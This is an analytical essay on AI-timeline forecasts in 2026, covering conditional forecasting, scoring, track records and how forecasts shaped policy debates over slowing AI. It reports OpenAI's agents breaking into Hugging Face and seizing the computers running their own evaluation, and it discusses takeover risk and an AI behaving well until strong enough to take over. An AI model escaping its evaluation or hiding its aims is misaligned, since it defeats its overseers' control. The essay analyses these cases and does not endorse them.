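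Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has two well-known questions about when general AI will arrive. Neither makes an exception for a slowdown, so users' forecasts have to account for the possibility of one. In late July 2026, the combined forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a stronger version that must also pass a test with a robot. Both questions require a public announcement, so a system that a company kept secret wouldn't count.

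The AI Futures Project published its April 2026 medians without stating an assumption about slowdowns. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) explained that they now assumed the fastest technically feasible development because they thought this more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This is the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also put the chance of an AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

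Forecasts of harm can also leave unclear what governments are assumed to do. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 what would happen under "business as usual". Climate scientists had trouble with that phrase because it could mean either that today's laws stay as they are or that governments keep reacting to accidents as they usually do, by passing new laws.

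| Forecast | Milestone | Latest figure | When people made it | Assumption about decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Median 2042 | December 2024 | Science continues undisrupted (as worded for the 2023 round) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 (superforecasters 2047) | April–May 2026 | None stated |
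| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | July 2026 | None |
| Metaculus | General AI, including a robot test | October 2032 | July 2026 | None |
| AI Futures Project, April | Automated Coder | Medians mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland) | April 2026 | None stated |
| AI Futures Project, August | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030 (Halstead) | August 2026 | Development as fast as technically feasible |
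| AI Futures Project, November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 | November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| *Prioritization of Risks* | A catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Above 10% by 2030 for 18 of 24 risks | Late 2025 | Business as usual |

Even the project's last two assumptions differ. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 meant AI was no longer developing as fast as technically feasible, but few people would call it a substantial slowdown.

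### What a headline of 46.5% hides

Suppose a forecaster gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a deliberate slowdown and a 15% chance with one. She puts the chance of a slowdown at 30%. Her unconditional forecast is

0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.465

A newspaper would report that the chance is a bit less than even, and the 45-point gap between her conditional forecasts would disappear.

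The headline forecast can also stay the same when the estimates behind it change. Suppose a technical breakthrough leads her to raise her forecast for the case without a slowdown from 60% to 70%. The breakthrough also alarms governments, so she raises the chance of a slowdown from 30% to 43%. Her unconditional forecast stays at about 46%, and people who follow only that figure would miss both changes.

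Forecasters can also appear to disagree when they have only answered different questions. Zvi Mowshowitz disputes the November forecast and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He adds that timelines will lengthen if companies or governments limit the pace. If his figure allows for that possibility and the project's doesn't, both could believe that the chance is 60% assuming no slowdown and 46.5% overall.

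### Why the gap isn't the effect of slowing down

Governments are more likely to impose a slowdown when progress is alarming, so the 45-point gap does not measure the effect of a slowdown, as it would if they imposed slowdowns at random. In a hypothetical set of 100 equally likely futures, the technology is advancing fast in 40.

| Technology | Futures with a slowdown | Chance of the milestone in them | Futures without a slowdown | Chance of the milestone in them |
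|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20 | 20% | 20 | 85% |
| Slow | 10 | 5% | 50 | 50% |

These figures are consistent with everything the forecaster said. The milestone arrives in an average of 4.5 of the 30 futures with a slowdown (15%) and in 42 of the 70 without one (60%), a gap of 45 points. But a slowdown lowers the chance of the milestone by 65 points if the technology is fast and by 45 if it is slow, which averages to 53 points over all 100 futures. The gap between her conditional forecasts understates this effect because two-thirds of the slowdowns involve fast technology, compared with only two-sevenths of the other futures.

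In symbols, with M for the milestone, S for a slowdown and *t* for the state of the technology, the chance if somebody imposed a slowdown regardless of *t* is

P(M | do(S)) = Σₜ P(M | S, t) P(t)

This equals 11% here. The ordinary conditional probability, P(M | S), uses P(t | S) in place of P(t) and equals 15%. The formula works only if nothing besides the state of the technology affects both the slowdown and the milestone. A war over Taiwan, for example, could affect both.

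The error can also go the other way. Perhaps companies and governments will agree to slow down only after research has stalled, when they have little to lose by it. Suppose the milestone has a 15% chance if research stalls and a 60% chance if it doesn't, whether or not they slow down. The forecaster would then publish the same two conditional forecasts, still 45 points apart, even though a slowdown would have no effect on the milestone.

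A conditional forecast can satisfy the theorem of Boeken and colleagues, and so stay correct after publication, without measuring a policy's effect. A forecaster could measure that effect by giving separate figures for fast and slow technical progress, or by specifying a slowdown that starts on a fixed date regardless of technical progress.

### When the assumption fails

If a forecast assumes that governments won't impose a slowdown, and they impose one in March 2027, the usual solution is to void the forecast and leave it unscored. This is fair to the forecaster, but someone whose assumptions always turn out to be false would never get a bad score.

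A vague assumption makes a forecast even harder to prove wrong. If there is no Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, a forecaster could argue that the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic together were a substantial slowdown. She might be right, but neither she nor her critics can settle the matter unless she said beforehand how long a pause would have to last, and at how many companies, to count.

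Another difficulty with the November forecast is that Lifland and colleagues are trying to make its assumption false by calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If they succeed, nobody will know whether they were right about 2027. That may be an excellent outcome, but readers will not be able to use this forecast to judge whether to trust their next one.

A forecaster can close part of this escape route by forecasting the assumption as well. Suppose there is a slowdown and the milestone doesn't arrive. The forecaster with the 46.5% headline gave that combination a probability of 0.30 × 0.85. A logarithmic score, for which lower is better, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

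−ln(0.30 × 0.85) = −ln 0.30 − ln 0.85 = 1.20 + 0.16

The first term scores her forecast of the slowdown, and the second scores her forecast of the milestone given a slowdown. A rival who had been 99% sure that nobody would slow AI down would get 4.6 for the first term alone. Both forecasters get a score whatever happens.

Early milestones also help. If a slowdown begins in October 2027, a forecaster who had put 40% on arrival by the end of September can still be scored on the first nine months of the year. Medical researchers do something similar when a patient leaves a trial, counting the time up to the day she left. This scoring is unfair, though, if governments acted in October because the milestone was weeks away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but criticizes the company for being imprecise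 and giving no intermediate predictions. It then tries to work out what should happen along the way if Anthropic is right.

Finally, someone has to decide whether AI has reached the milestone. Automated Coder and Superhuman AI Researcher both depend on what a company would prefer to do, and no company will dismiss its staff to test this. The Forecasting Research Institute has a clear rule, that a majority of its panel decides, but the panel's members also made the forecasts. Metaculus publishes its tests in advance, but AI could pass them without being what most people mean by general AI, or fail them despite being what most people mean.

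Even a clear rule can penalise the right answer to a slightly different question. In the example with 100 futures, a forecaster asked how likely the milestone would be if nobody slowed AI down should say 64%, the average over all 100. Fast technology is less common in the futures where nobody actually slows AI down, and the milestone arrives in 60% of them. Scoring the forecaster on those futures alone would make her look slightly overconfident, although her answer was correct.

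### The record so far

People can already grade forecasts of some steps towards AGI, though not yet forecasts of AGI itself. In the 2021 scenario he became known for, Kokotajlo expected American restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and an AI that beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in late 2022, according to Astral Codex Ten. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen. The forecast was still impressive for 2021, though this assessment comes from Scott Alexander, who was by then working with Kokotajlo.

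*AI 2027* is harder to grade because the result depends so much on which claims one counts. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario. A critic quoted on Second Thoughts objected that this figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the project's own estimate, AI was giving only 17% of the predicted boost to research. A member of the project replied that the leading laboratories' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimated pace to 70–90% and acknowledged that China had apparently not consolidated its AI projects by then, as the scenario had predicted it would. The public also paid less attention to AI than predicted, at least on the survey measure the forecasters had chosen.

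The project's forecast dates have moved both earlier and later. On the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but that his median was later by the time they published. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a new model from December 2025 that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. By April, Lifland's median for Automated Coder had moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. In November, his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

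Such swings are less surprising when one looks at the arithmetic. In August the project mainly used coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If *u* is today's uplift, *U* is the uplift at which Automated Coder arrives, and *u* − 1 doubles every *D* months, the time left in months is

T = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at Automated Coder and a doubling time of five months. Together they imply that Automated Coder will arrive in 21 months, in May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the forecasters derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, moves the date to late 2027. If today's uplift is instead 1.2, the date becomes mid-2029. That figure is the top of the range METR found in a study that it thought was biased downwards.

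In August, Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on uplift, revenue and time horizons, gave nearly the same date, and he took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. Less than three months later, METR's investigation at Anthropic led the project to estimate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the probability of so large a speed-up by November had been below 4%. Other forecasters were surprised too. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

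Events that a good forecaster gives a 4% chance should happen about one time in 25, so one miss doesn't prove the model is bad. But it is a reason to be cautious about the agreement among the project's new methods, which give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these methods depend on data from the same company over the same few months, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. Naam considers the forecasts far too aggressive, because workplace data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks.

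Larger groups have mostly erred by expecting progress too late. AI Impacts' median forecast moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059, then 2047, then 2042. Forecasters who use the available evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise next. Three moves in the same direction could be chance, but they suggest that researchers were slow to react to new evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

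### Probabilities of extinction

In 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely on such numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They first published the essay in 2024 and reposted it in 2026 because, in their view, the estimates had become more influential but no more rigorous.

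They say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count past cases, as car insurers do. But there are no past cases of extinction by AI, and comparisons with extinct animals or the industrial revolution give no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory. Scientists can partly do this for asteroid impacts because those are purely physical, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is subjective judgement, which may be no more than a guess expressed as a number.

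Narayanan and Kapoor object partly on democratic grounds. They argue that a government that restricts the release of AI models burdens people who would benefit from them, so it owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept, and a forecaster's hunch isn't enough. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

Forecasters can answer that a government has to act on some view of the risk. Doing nothing makes sense only if the risk is small or no action would reduce it, and those are also judgements without a reference class. A number at least makes the judgement explicit. If a minister calls extinction "a remote possibility", her colleagues may take her to mean one in a hundred or one in a million.

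Forecasters can also predict smaller disasters, which would leave people alive to check the forecasts. In September 2026 the economist Tim Harford described a project involving Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for his work on superforecasters. In the project, AI systems estimate the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a thousand lives or a billion pounds up to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest loss at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. If their estimates for the small losses prove accurate, there would be some reason to trust their estimates for the large ones.

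Small disasters help forecasters predict large ones only if both have similar causes. Accidents and cyberattacks may well grow from small to large, so a forecaster could learn from the small ones. But an AI that behaved well until it was strong enough to take over would cause no smaller disasters first, and many of the people who quote high probabilities worry about this case. Here Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has shown these probabilities to be reliable. A government would do better to justify a restriction by what AI systems have already done, such as breaking into Hugging Face, than by a survey median of 10%.

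Another defect of the median as a guide to policy is that AI Impacts' question doesn't specify what governments will do about the risk. A researcher might answer 10% because she thinks the danger is modest, or because she thinks it is enormous but governments will probably deal with it.

### RAND's advice

In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts but doubt that they will become routine unless senior officials insist on them. The AI Futures Project can already make some of these forecasts. Since August, its model has simulated the leading company's training run, so the forecasters can estimate the effect of a policy that reduced compute.

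Sarma and colleagues also say that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Their own review falls a little short of this. They disclose that GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, made by three such organisations, did most of the drafting, while researchers directed, checked and revised the work. They were right to disclose this, and using the models doesn't invalidate their advice, but it gives readers a reason to check details. For example, the review says the AI Impacts question about occupations requires economic deployment as well as capability. But Grace and colleagues report when occupations would become "fully automatable", which depends on what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them.

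Some decisions don't depend on a forecast date. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments keep investing in innovation whatever the timeline, and adjust workforce policies to the job losses they observe. For other decisions, they propose triggers, which are observable events that would make planners reconsider. One is an AI that completes multi-week software projects by itself, and another is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

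A trigger avoids the problem of the failed assumption, because a slowdown only postpones the trigger. But somebody has to notice when the trigger occurs. The nearest published figure for the second trigger is Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research in August 2026. Governments currently depend on Anthropic to tell them when that share passes half.

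## Cases: what AI forecasts have done to decisions about AI

A government that has promised to wait for a trigger may still act sooner because a forecast alarmed it. To credit a decision to a forecast, we would want to know that the decision-maker had read the forecast, said it mattered, acted soon afterwards and had no other strong reason to act. Few cases meet all four conditions, because people who make large decisions about AI hear many forecasts and also have rivals, investors or voters to think about.

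### "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence until the company fired him in April 2024. Two months later he published "Situational Awareness", a series of essays totaling about 165 pages. He argued that in four years OpenAI's models had gone from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2) to that of a bright high-school student (GPT-4). Training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing roughly threefold a year. If both trends continued, he expected another jump of the same size by 2027, and he called AGI by then "strikingly plausible". He thought millions of copies of such an AI could then do a decade's worth of algorithmic research in a year or less.

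He also advised laboratories to protect their secrets from Chinese spies and America to build the power plants and data centres at home. He expected the government to take over the work by 2027 or 2028, in something like the Manhattan Project. He wanted the United States to be far enough ahead of China, perhaps by two years, to have time to work on safety. His advice to hurry applied immediately, but the time for safety would come only once America had that lead.

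Aschenbrenner then started a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness. According to Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important*, he raised $100 million and turned it into $40 billion. This is good evidence that he foresaw the AI boom, but it does little to show that he caused it. His investors knew the forecast, since they were paying him to bet on it, but early backers such as Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross were already investing heavily in AI. Buying a chipmaker's shares from another investor also doesn't pay for a data centre, and $40 billion is small beside the $725 billion that four technology companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. Journalists had reported in March 2024, before the essays came out, that Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing a $100 billion data centre.

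In July 2026 the chip stocks held by Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund collapsed, while software companies it had bet against rallied. Mint's *From Nvidia to gold* reports that the fund sold about $16 billion of shares in a single trade and ended the quarter down 65%. By early August it was investing again, with a $400 million bet, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026). In November, Aschenbrenner sent his investors a 167-page letter. In it he backs Anthropic and expects Nvidia to lose its protection from competitors, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026).

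The letter is the clearest case of an AI forecast influencing investors. It recommended Sharon, a little-known company that sells computing power, and Hindustan Times reports that the shares rose by more than 50% after the letter circulated one weekend. The short interval leaves little time for other causes, as with bond prices after a Federal Reserve announcement. But a higher share price adds to the world's computing power only if Sharon uses it to raise money and buy chips. Good news about AI also doesn't reliably raise share prices. When an Anthropic researcher announced that Claude had helped him solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, Anthropic's shares fell.

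Aschenbrenner has a lot to gain if people believe him about Anthropic. It is one of his fund's largest bets, and he is married to Dario Amodei's chief of staff. He thinks the company's annualised revenue could reach $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, 15 times the current rate, or $420 billion under heavy restrictions. Most forecasters don't offer a pair of conditional forecasts like this. It implies that the restrictions would reduce Anthropic's potential revenue by almost two-thirds but still leave it at about five times the current level. An investor who believed this would have less reason to fear regulation than one who read only the $1.2 trillion figure.

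The evidence that "Situational Awareness" encouraged competition with China is mostly that a later policy proposal resembled it. Ivanka Trump recommended the essays online in September 2024, so they had reached at least one person close to the next president. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. Aschenbrenner had made the same comparison five months earlier, but so had other people, and the commission's job is to look for ways China might get ahead. The United States had already limited chip exports to China in 2022, before the essays were published. The essays probably gave people who already wanted to compete a better argument and a predicted date for AGI.

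### AI 2027 in Washington

In May 2025, less than two months after *AI 2027* came out, Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat that he had read it. Such plain evidence that a forecast reached someone so senior is unusual, but the evidence that it changed his mind is much weaker. In February, before it was published, he had told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety wouldn't win the AI future. In the Douthat interview, he was unsure whether America could pause. The administration's policy went on as before, and in July it titled its AI plan "Winning the Race", though Vance may have privately become more worried.

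He also read a scenario in which two governments race, and a reader can draw a lesson from the race as easily as from the catastrophe. Someone who thinks China will never stop will find the race ending alarming but still not want to pause.

Some people in Washington influenced *AI 2027* before it was published. In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction*, Kokotajlo said that congressional staffers and think-tank researchers were among the hundred or so people who commented on a draft, and that his group asked them what they thought politics would look like. An early draft had California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, becoming law. The governor vetoed it, and the published version assumed no meaningful regulation. An official who concludes from *AI 2027* that regulation is unlikely is therefore partly relying on what people around him already expected.

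The most obvious candidate for a bill influenced by AI forecasts is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*, an episode of the foreign-policy podcast The Long Game, dates the bill to 23 September 2026. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Casar says the bill is needed to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". *AI 2027* describes this danger, but people were warning of it decades earlier. The bill came nearly 18 months after *AI 2027* and about two months after AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The timing suggests that the break-in mattered more, although a legislator who had never heard anyone predict a loss of control might have treated the break-in as an ordinary hack.

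### Did the warnings speed AI up?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks that people who warned of imminent AGI wanted to slow AI down but instead sped it up. In his early 2026 essay *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that the warnings gave AI companies free publicity. He also argues that they helped convince the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival, because the people warning seemed independent of the industry. Marcus builds on an essay by Casey Mock, who adds that the forecasters expected politicians to respond sensibly to a careful argument and never allowed for impulsive politicians.

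Their main example is Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. When Amodei refused to let the military use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones with no human in the loop, Hegseth turned to OpenAI, which signed a contract that Marcus considers weak. Marcus says hype was "perhaps in part" why Hegseth was so aggressive, but he quotes no statement in which Hegseth mentions a forecast. The dispute can also be explained without one, since a defence secretary might act the same way over any product he thought useful if he resented the supplier telling him how to use it.

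The history of the companies includes better evidence for Marcus's claim. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning that AI would probably kill everyone, had done more than anybody else to accelerate AGI. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman made that decision with others, and he says that he knew the warnings and that they mattered. He may have enjoyed teasing a critic, and he had other reasons to found a company, but his account is specific and doesn't flatter him.

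Concern about AI's dangers helped lead Amodei both to co-found a company that speeds AI up and, as its chief executive, to ask Congress to slow it down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he was working on AI's risks by 2016 and wondered whether to be in the field at all. He chose to help found Anthropic to build AI carefully and push others to do the same. He admits that this works best if Anthropic leads, and that leading also accelerates the field.

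Marcus and Mock also hold that the forecasts were wrong, which is a different complaint. A forecast can be correct partly because it sped things up, like the analyst's 50% in the race example. Marcus wrote in the summer of 2025 that timelines of two to three years "don't even pass the sniff test", and listed things that language models couldn't reliably do, such as follow the rules of chess. Those timelines run until mid-2028, so it is too early to say whether he was right. But METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled makes it harder to claim that the predicted trajectory never materialises.

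The opposite claim, that warnings built support for restraint, fits later events better than earlier ones. When Yudkowsky was warning investors and programmers in the 2000s and 2010s, there was no industry to restrain, and the people most excited by the idea of AGI were free to start one. The AI company employees who signed the July 2026 letter knew the forecasts well, but they had also watched the technology from inside, so the forecasts alone don't explain why they signed. The early warnings probably did more to start the race, and the later ones more to build support for slowing it. Marcus could accept this and still reply that the first effect was larger.

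### November 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR published its finding about Anthropic. Five days later, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project shortened their forecasts, citing METR's report as the biggest single reason. They calculated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research as much as it does five months later in the *AI 2027* scenario. They called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow the most advanced development. They thought the companies weren't on track to make an automated researcher safe, and that China could probably steal the recipe for it.

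The new dates in this forecast made its authors' existing demand more urgent but did not otherwise change it. They had published *AI 2040*, their plan for a slowdown, in July, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions that they had also written proposals for American regulation by mid-August, when their forecasts had barely moved.

Paul Christiano made similar predictions the same month. He helped to invent the method that companies use to train chatbots on human ratings, and later led safety at the American government's AI institute. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. He thinks the risk of an AI takeover in that year is closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers go at full speed. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin,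 2026) reproduces three lectures in which he compares the chance of an eventual takeover to a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He wants laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, a laboratory that saw its AI going wrong could not risk stopping, because a thief could continue the work.

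Christiano states his assumptions unusually clearly. He puts the risk of takeover lower overall than if development goes at full speed, so he must expect developers to take some precautions and expect those precautions to work at least a little. He also sits on the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI, and on the committee that oversees the company's safety and security. He made these predictions as a private citizen, which is a reasonable way to separate his opinions from the board's. But unlike most forecasters, he can put his proposal to people who could carry it out, and his seat on the committee gives him a duty to the public beyond making good estimates.

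Both forecasts agree with METR's measurement, but Zvi Mowshowitz presents them as reactions to METR's report, so they partly count the same evidence again. He also asks why people needed METR when OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing the same acceleration for months. One answer is that the companies, unlike METR, gain from being believed. An outsider's confirmation was worth waiting for, even if the forecasters should have given the companies' statements more weight.

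The AI researcher Ege Erdil had not moved as far. He debated Kokotajlo in late November on the podcast that had interviewed Christiano. Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They still agreed that the world needs a plan, and that America should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty. Their agreement supports Holly Elmore's argument that good policy needn't depend on an exact timeline.

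### Forecasts or break-ins?

Calls to slow down were growing before any of these forecasts, and the summer's security incidents are an obvious alternative explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic had reason to pause in August even without a forecast, because their own models had broken into other organisations. Amodei's first essay on pacing and the Sanders–Casar bill both came in September, too early for the November forecasts to have caused them. KSL describes the essay as a response to mounting concerns about runaway AI.

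Anthropic's later measures are harder to explain. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training its next model, by at least six weeks, to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to the plan, reports him as writing that no safety or security incident triggered the delay. The November forecasts probably didn't prompt the delay either, because Sam McCandlish had already promised new safety and security steps in the coming weeks. He did so on 5 November, in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, five days before the AI Futures Project published its new dates.

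The condition for ending a measure can partly show whether an incident or a forecast caused it. A company that pauses because of a break-in can resume once it has fixed the fault, but repairs aren't enough if it slowed down because it expects AI to improve itself. Anthropic now bars any new model that advances the frontier from working on its successors for 14 days, except on safety. That rule responds to what models may soon be able to do, so it looks more like a reaction to a forecast, though the forecast may be Anthropic's own.

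Forecasts also affect how people interpret incidents, and incidents affect what people forecast. In his lectures, Christiano uses the Hugging Face attack as evidence. OpenAI's agents took over the computers running their own evaluation, and he thinks the attack followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would. The agents lacked the ambition to take over completely, and they didn't treat humans as obstacles. People who expect AI to become uncontrollable will see the attack as an early version of a takeover, while people who don't will see a badly secured test. The attack gave both groups a reason to improve security, but only the first has a reason to slow the whole field.

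### The response by early December

Amodei rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he values the benefits, and he thinks people can build it safely. In the same essay, he criticises people who treat AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments choose. But "infeasible" is a prediction about those choices, and Amodei, as the head of a leading laboratory, helps to decide whether it comes true. His claim that a pause is undesirable is a reason that people can dispute. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that the right choices would make the risks very small.

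He did propose a law with five elements, including mandatory risk assessments and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies could use a much more capable model to improve the next one. The next day, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time each step would gain.

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
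|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days, required from January 2027 | About 2 months to a Superhuman AI Researcher; 3.5–5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up while AI research is being automated | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two milestones |
| One pretraining run delayed by six weeks | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |

These are conditional forecasts, the kind Sarma and colleagues wanted. A legislator can use them to compare policies without deciding whether the milestone will arrive in 2027 or 2035. The order of the estimates is probably more reliable than the numbers. The first estimate is based on the generous assumption that the rule covers every small improvement to an AI model, and Lifland thinks the last is slightly too low. An earlier version of the forecasting model had also just failed to predict November's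 evidence.

According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right. Anthropic may lose much of its lead in six weeks while the technology is barely delayed, since its researchers keep working and its rivals don't wait. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that America is serious, and then negotiations. He thinks the slowdown needs to last many years, far longer than any American lead.

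The AI Futures Project wrote about waiting periods before Amodei proposed one. Its policy designs may have influenced him more than its forecast dates did, though the resemblance doesn't prove that he took the idea from the project.

Other companies conceded less. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI agreed to some form of embedded evaluators. OpenAI also published figures on how well its models predict text after initial training alone, and suggested that the industry could use this measure to help set its pace. According to *AI #195*, OpenAI and Google each released new models in the fortnight after METR's report, while forecasters were calling for a pause, and Anthropic went public on 19 November. No company accepted the pause that Christiano or the AI Futures Project had asked for.

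In Washington, Amodei's proposals met what Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, calls a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Casar replied to the essay that laws are better than blog posts, and again asked for a permanent ban on superintelligence. Some in the industry objected from the other side, including the founder of one AI start-up, who argued that the plan would let large companies write the rules and would give too much power to a regulator without oversight. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January. In early December, Amodei's law and Casar's ban were both still proposals. People on several sides could cite the forecasts, but the forecasts had not yet led to a binding rule.

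### When a laboratory predicts its own product

In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI wanted an AI able to work as a research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He described these as goals that the company might completely fail to reach. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal.

March 2028 is a target, and OpenAI can move researchers and chips to meet it. The target also implies a prediction, because a company wouldn't sensibly announce one it thought was impossible. Newspapers, rivals and investors may drop the word "goal" and repeat the date as a forecast. A rival that takes the date seriously has a reason to aim for an earlier one.

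A forecast differs from a target in what would make the speaker change the date. A forecaster should change it when the evidence changes, but a company with a target may respond to bad news by spending more and keeping the date, as chipmakers did when Moore's curve became hard to keep up with. If OpenAI learned that it would have its automated researcher a year early, a forecaster would revise the date, while OpenAI would have to decide whether it was ready to use the system.

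A forecast's audience also affects how much to trust it. On Alphabet's earnings call of 28 October 2026, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI was already helping Google to train and release models faster. According to therandomarchivist's *2027*, he expected further acceleration over the next 12 months. Investors, the audience for such calls, like to hear that a company is speeding up, though that doesn't make the prediction false. American law gives listed companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that include proper warnings, but the protection doesn't cover statements made in an initial public offering. A forecast in Anthropic's listing documents would therefore carry more legal risk than one in an essay by its chief executive, which is some reason to trust it more.

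Laboratories also use forecasts to influence governments. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. In the same document it asked for tighter controls on chip exports and for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. The prediction made the requests urgent, and the new power would have helped make the prediction come true. The administration made it easier to build data centres, as it had wanted to do anyway. But in July it agreed to let Nvidia resume selling some AI chips to China, the opposite of what Anthropic had asked for.

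One statement can be a prediction, a target and a sales pitch at once. The most important questions about OpenAI's March 2028 target are why the company chose it and under what circumstances it would choose to miss it. If OpenAI followed Christiano's advice and stopped improving its algorithms until it could protect them, it would probably miss the date. It would be unfair to call that a failed forecast, because the company would have made a decision about AI's course.
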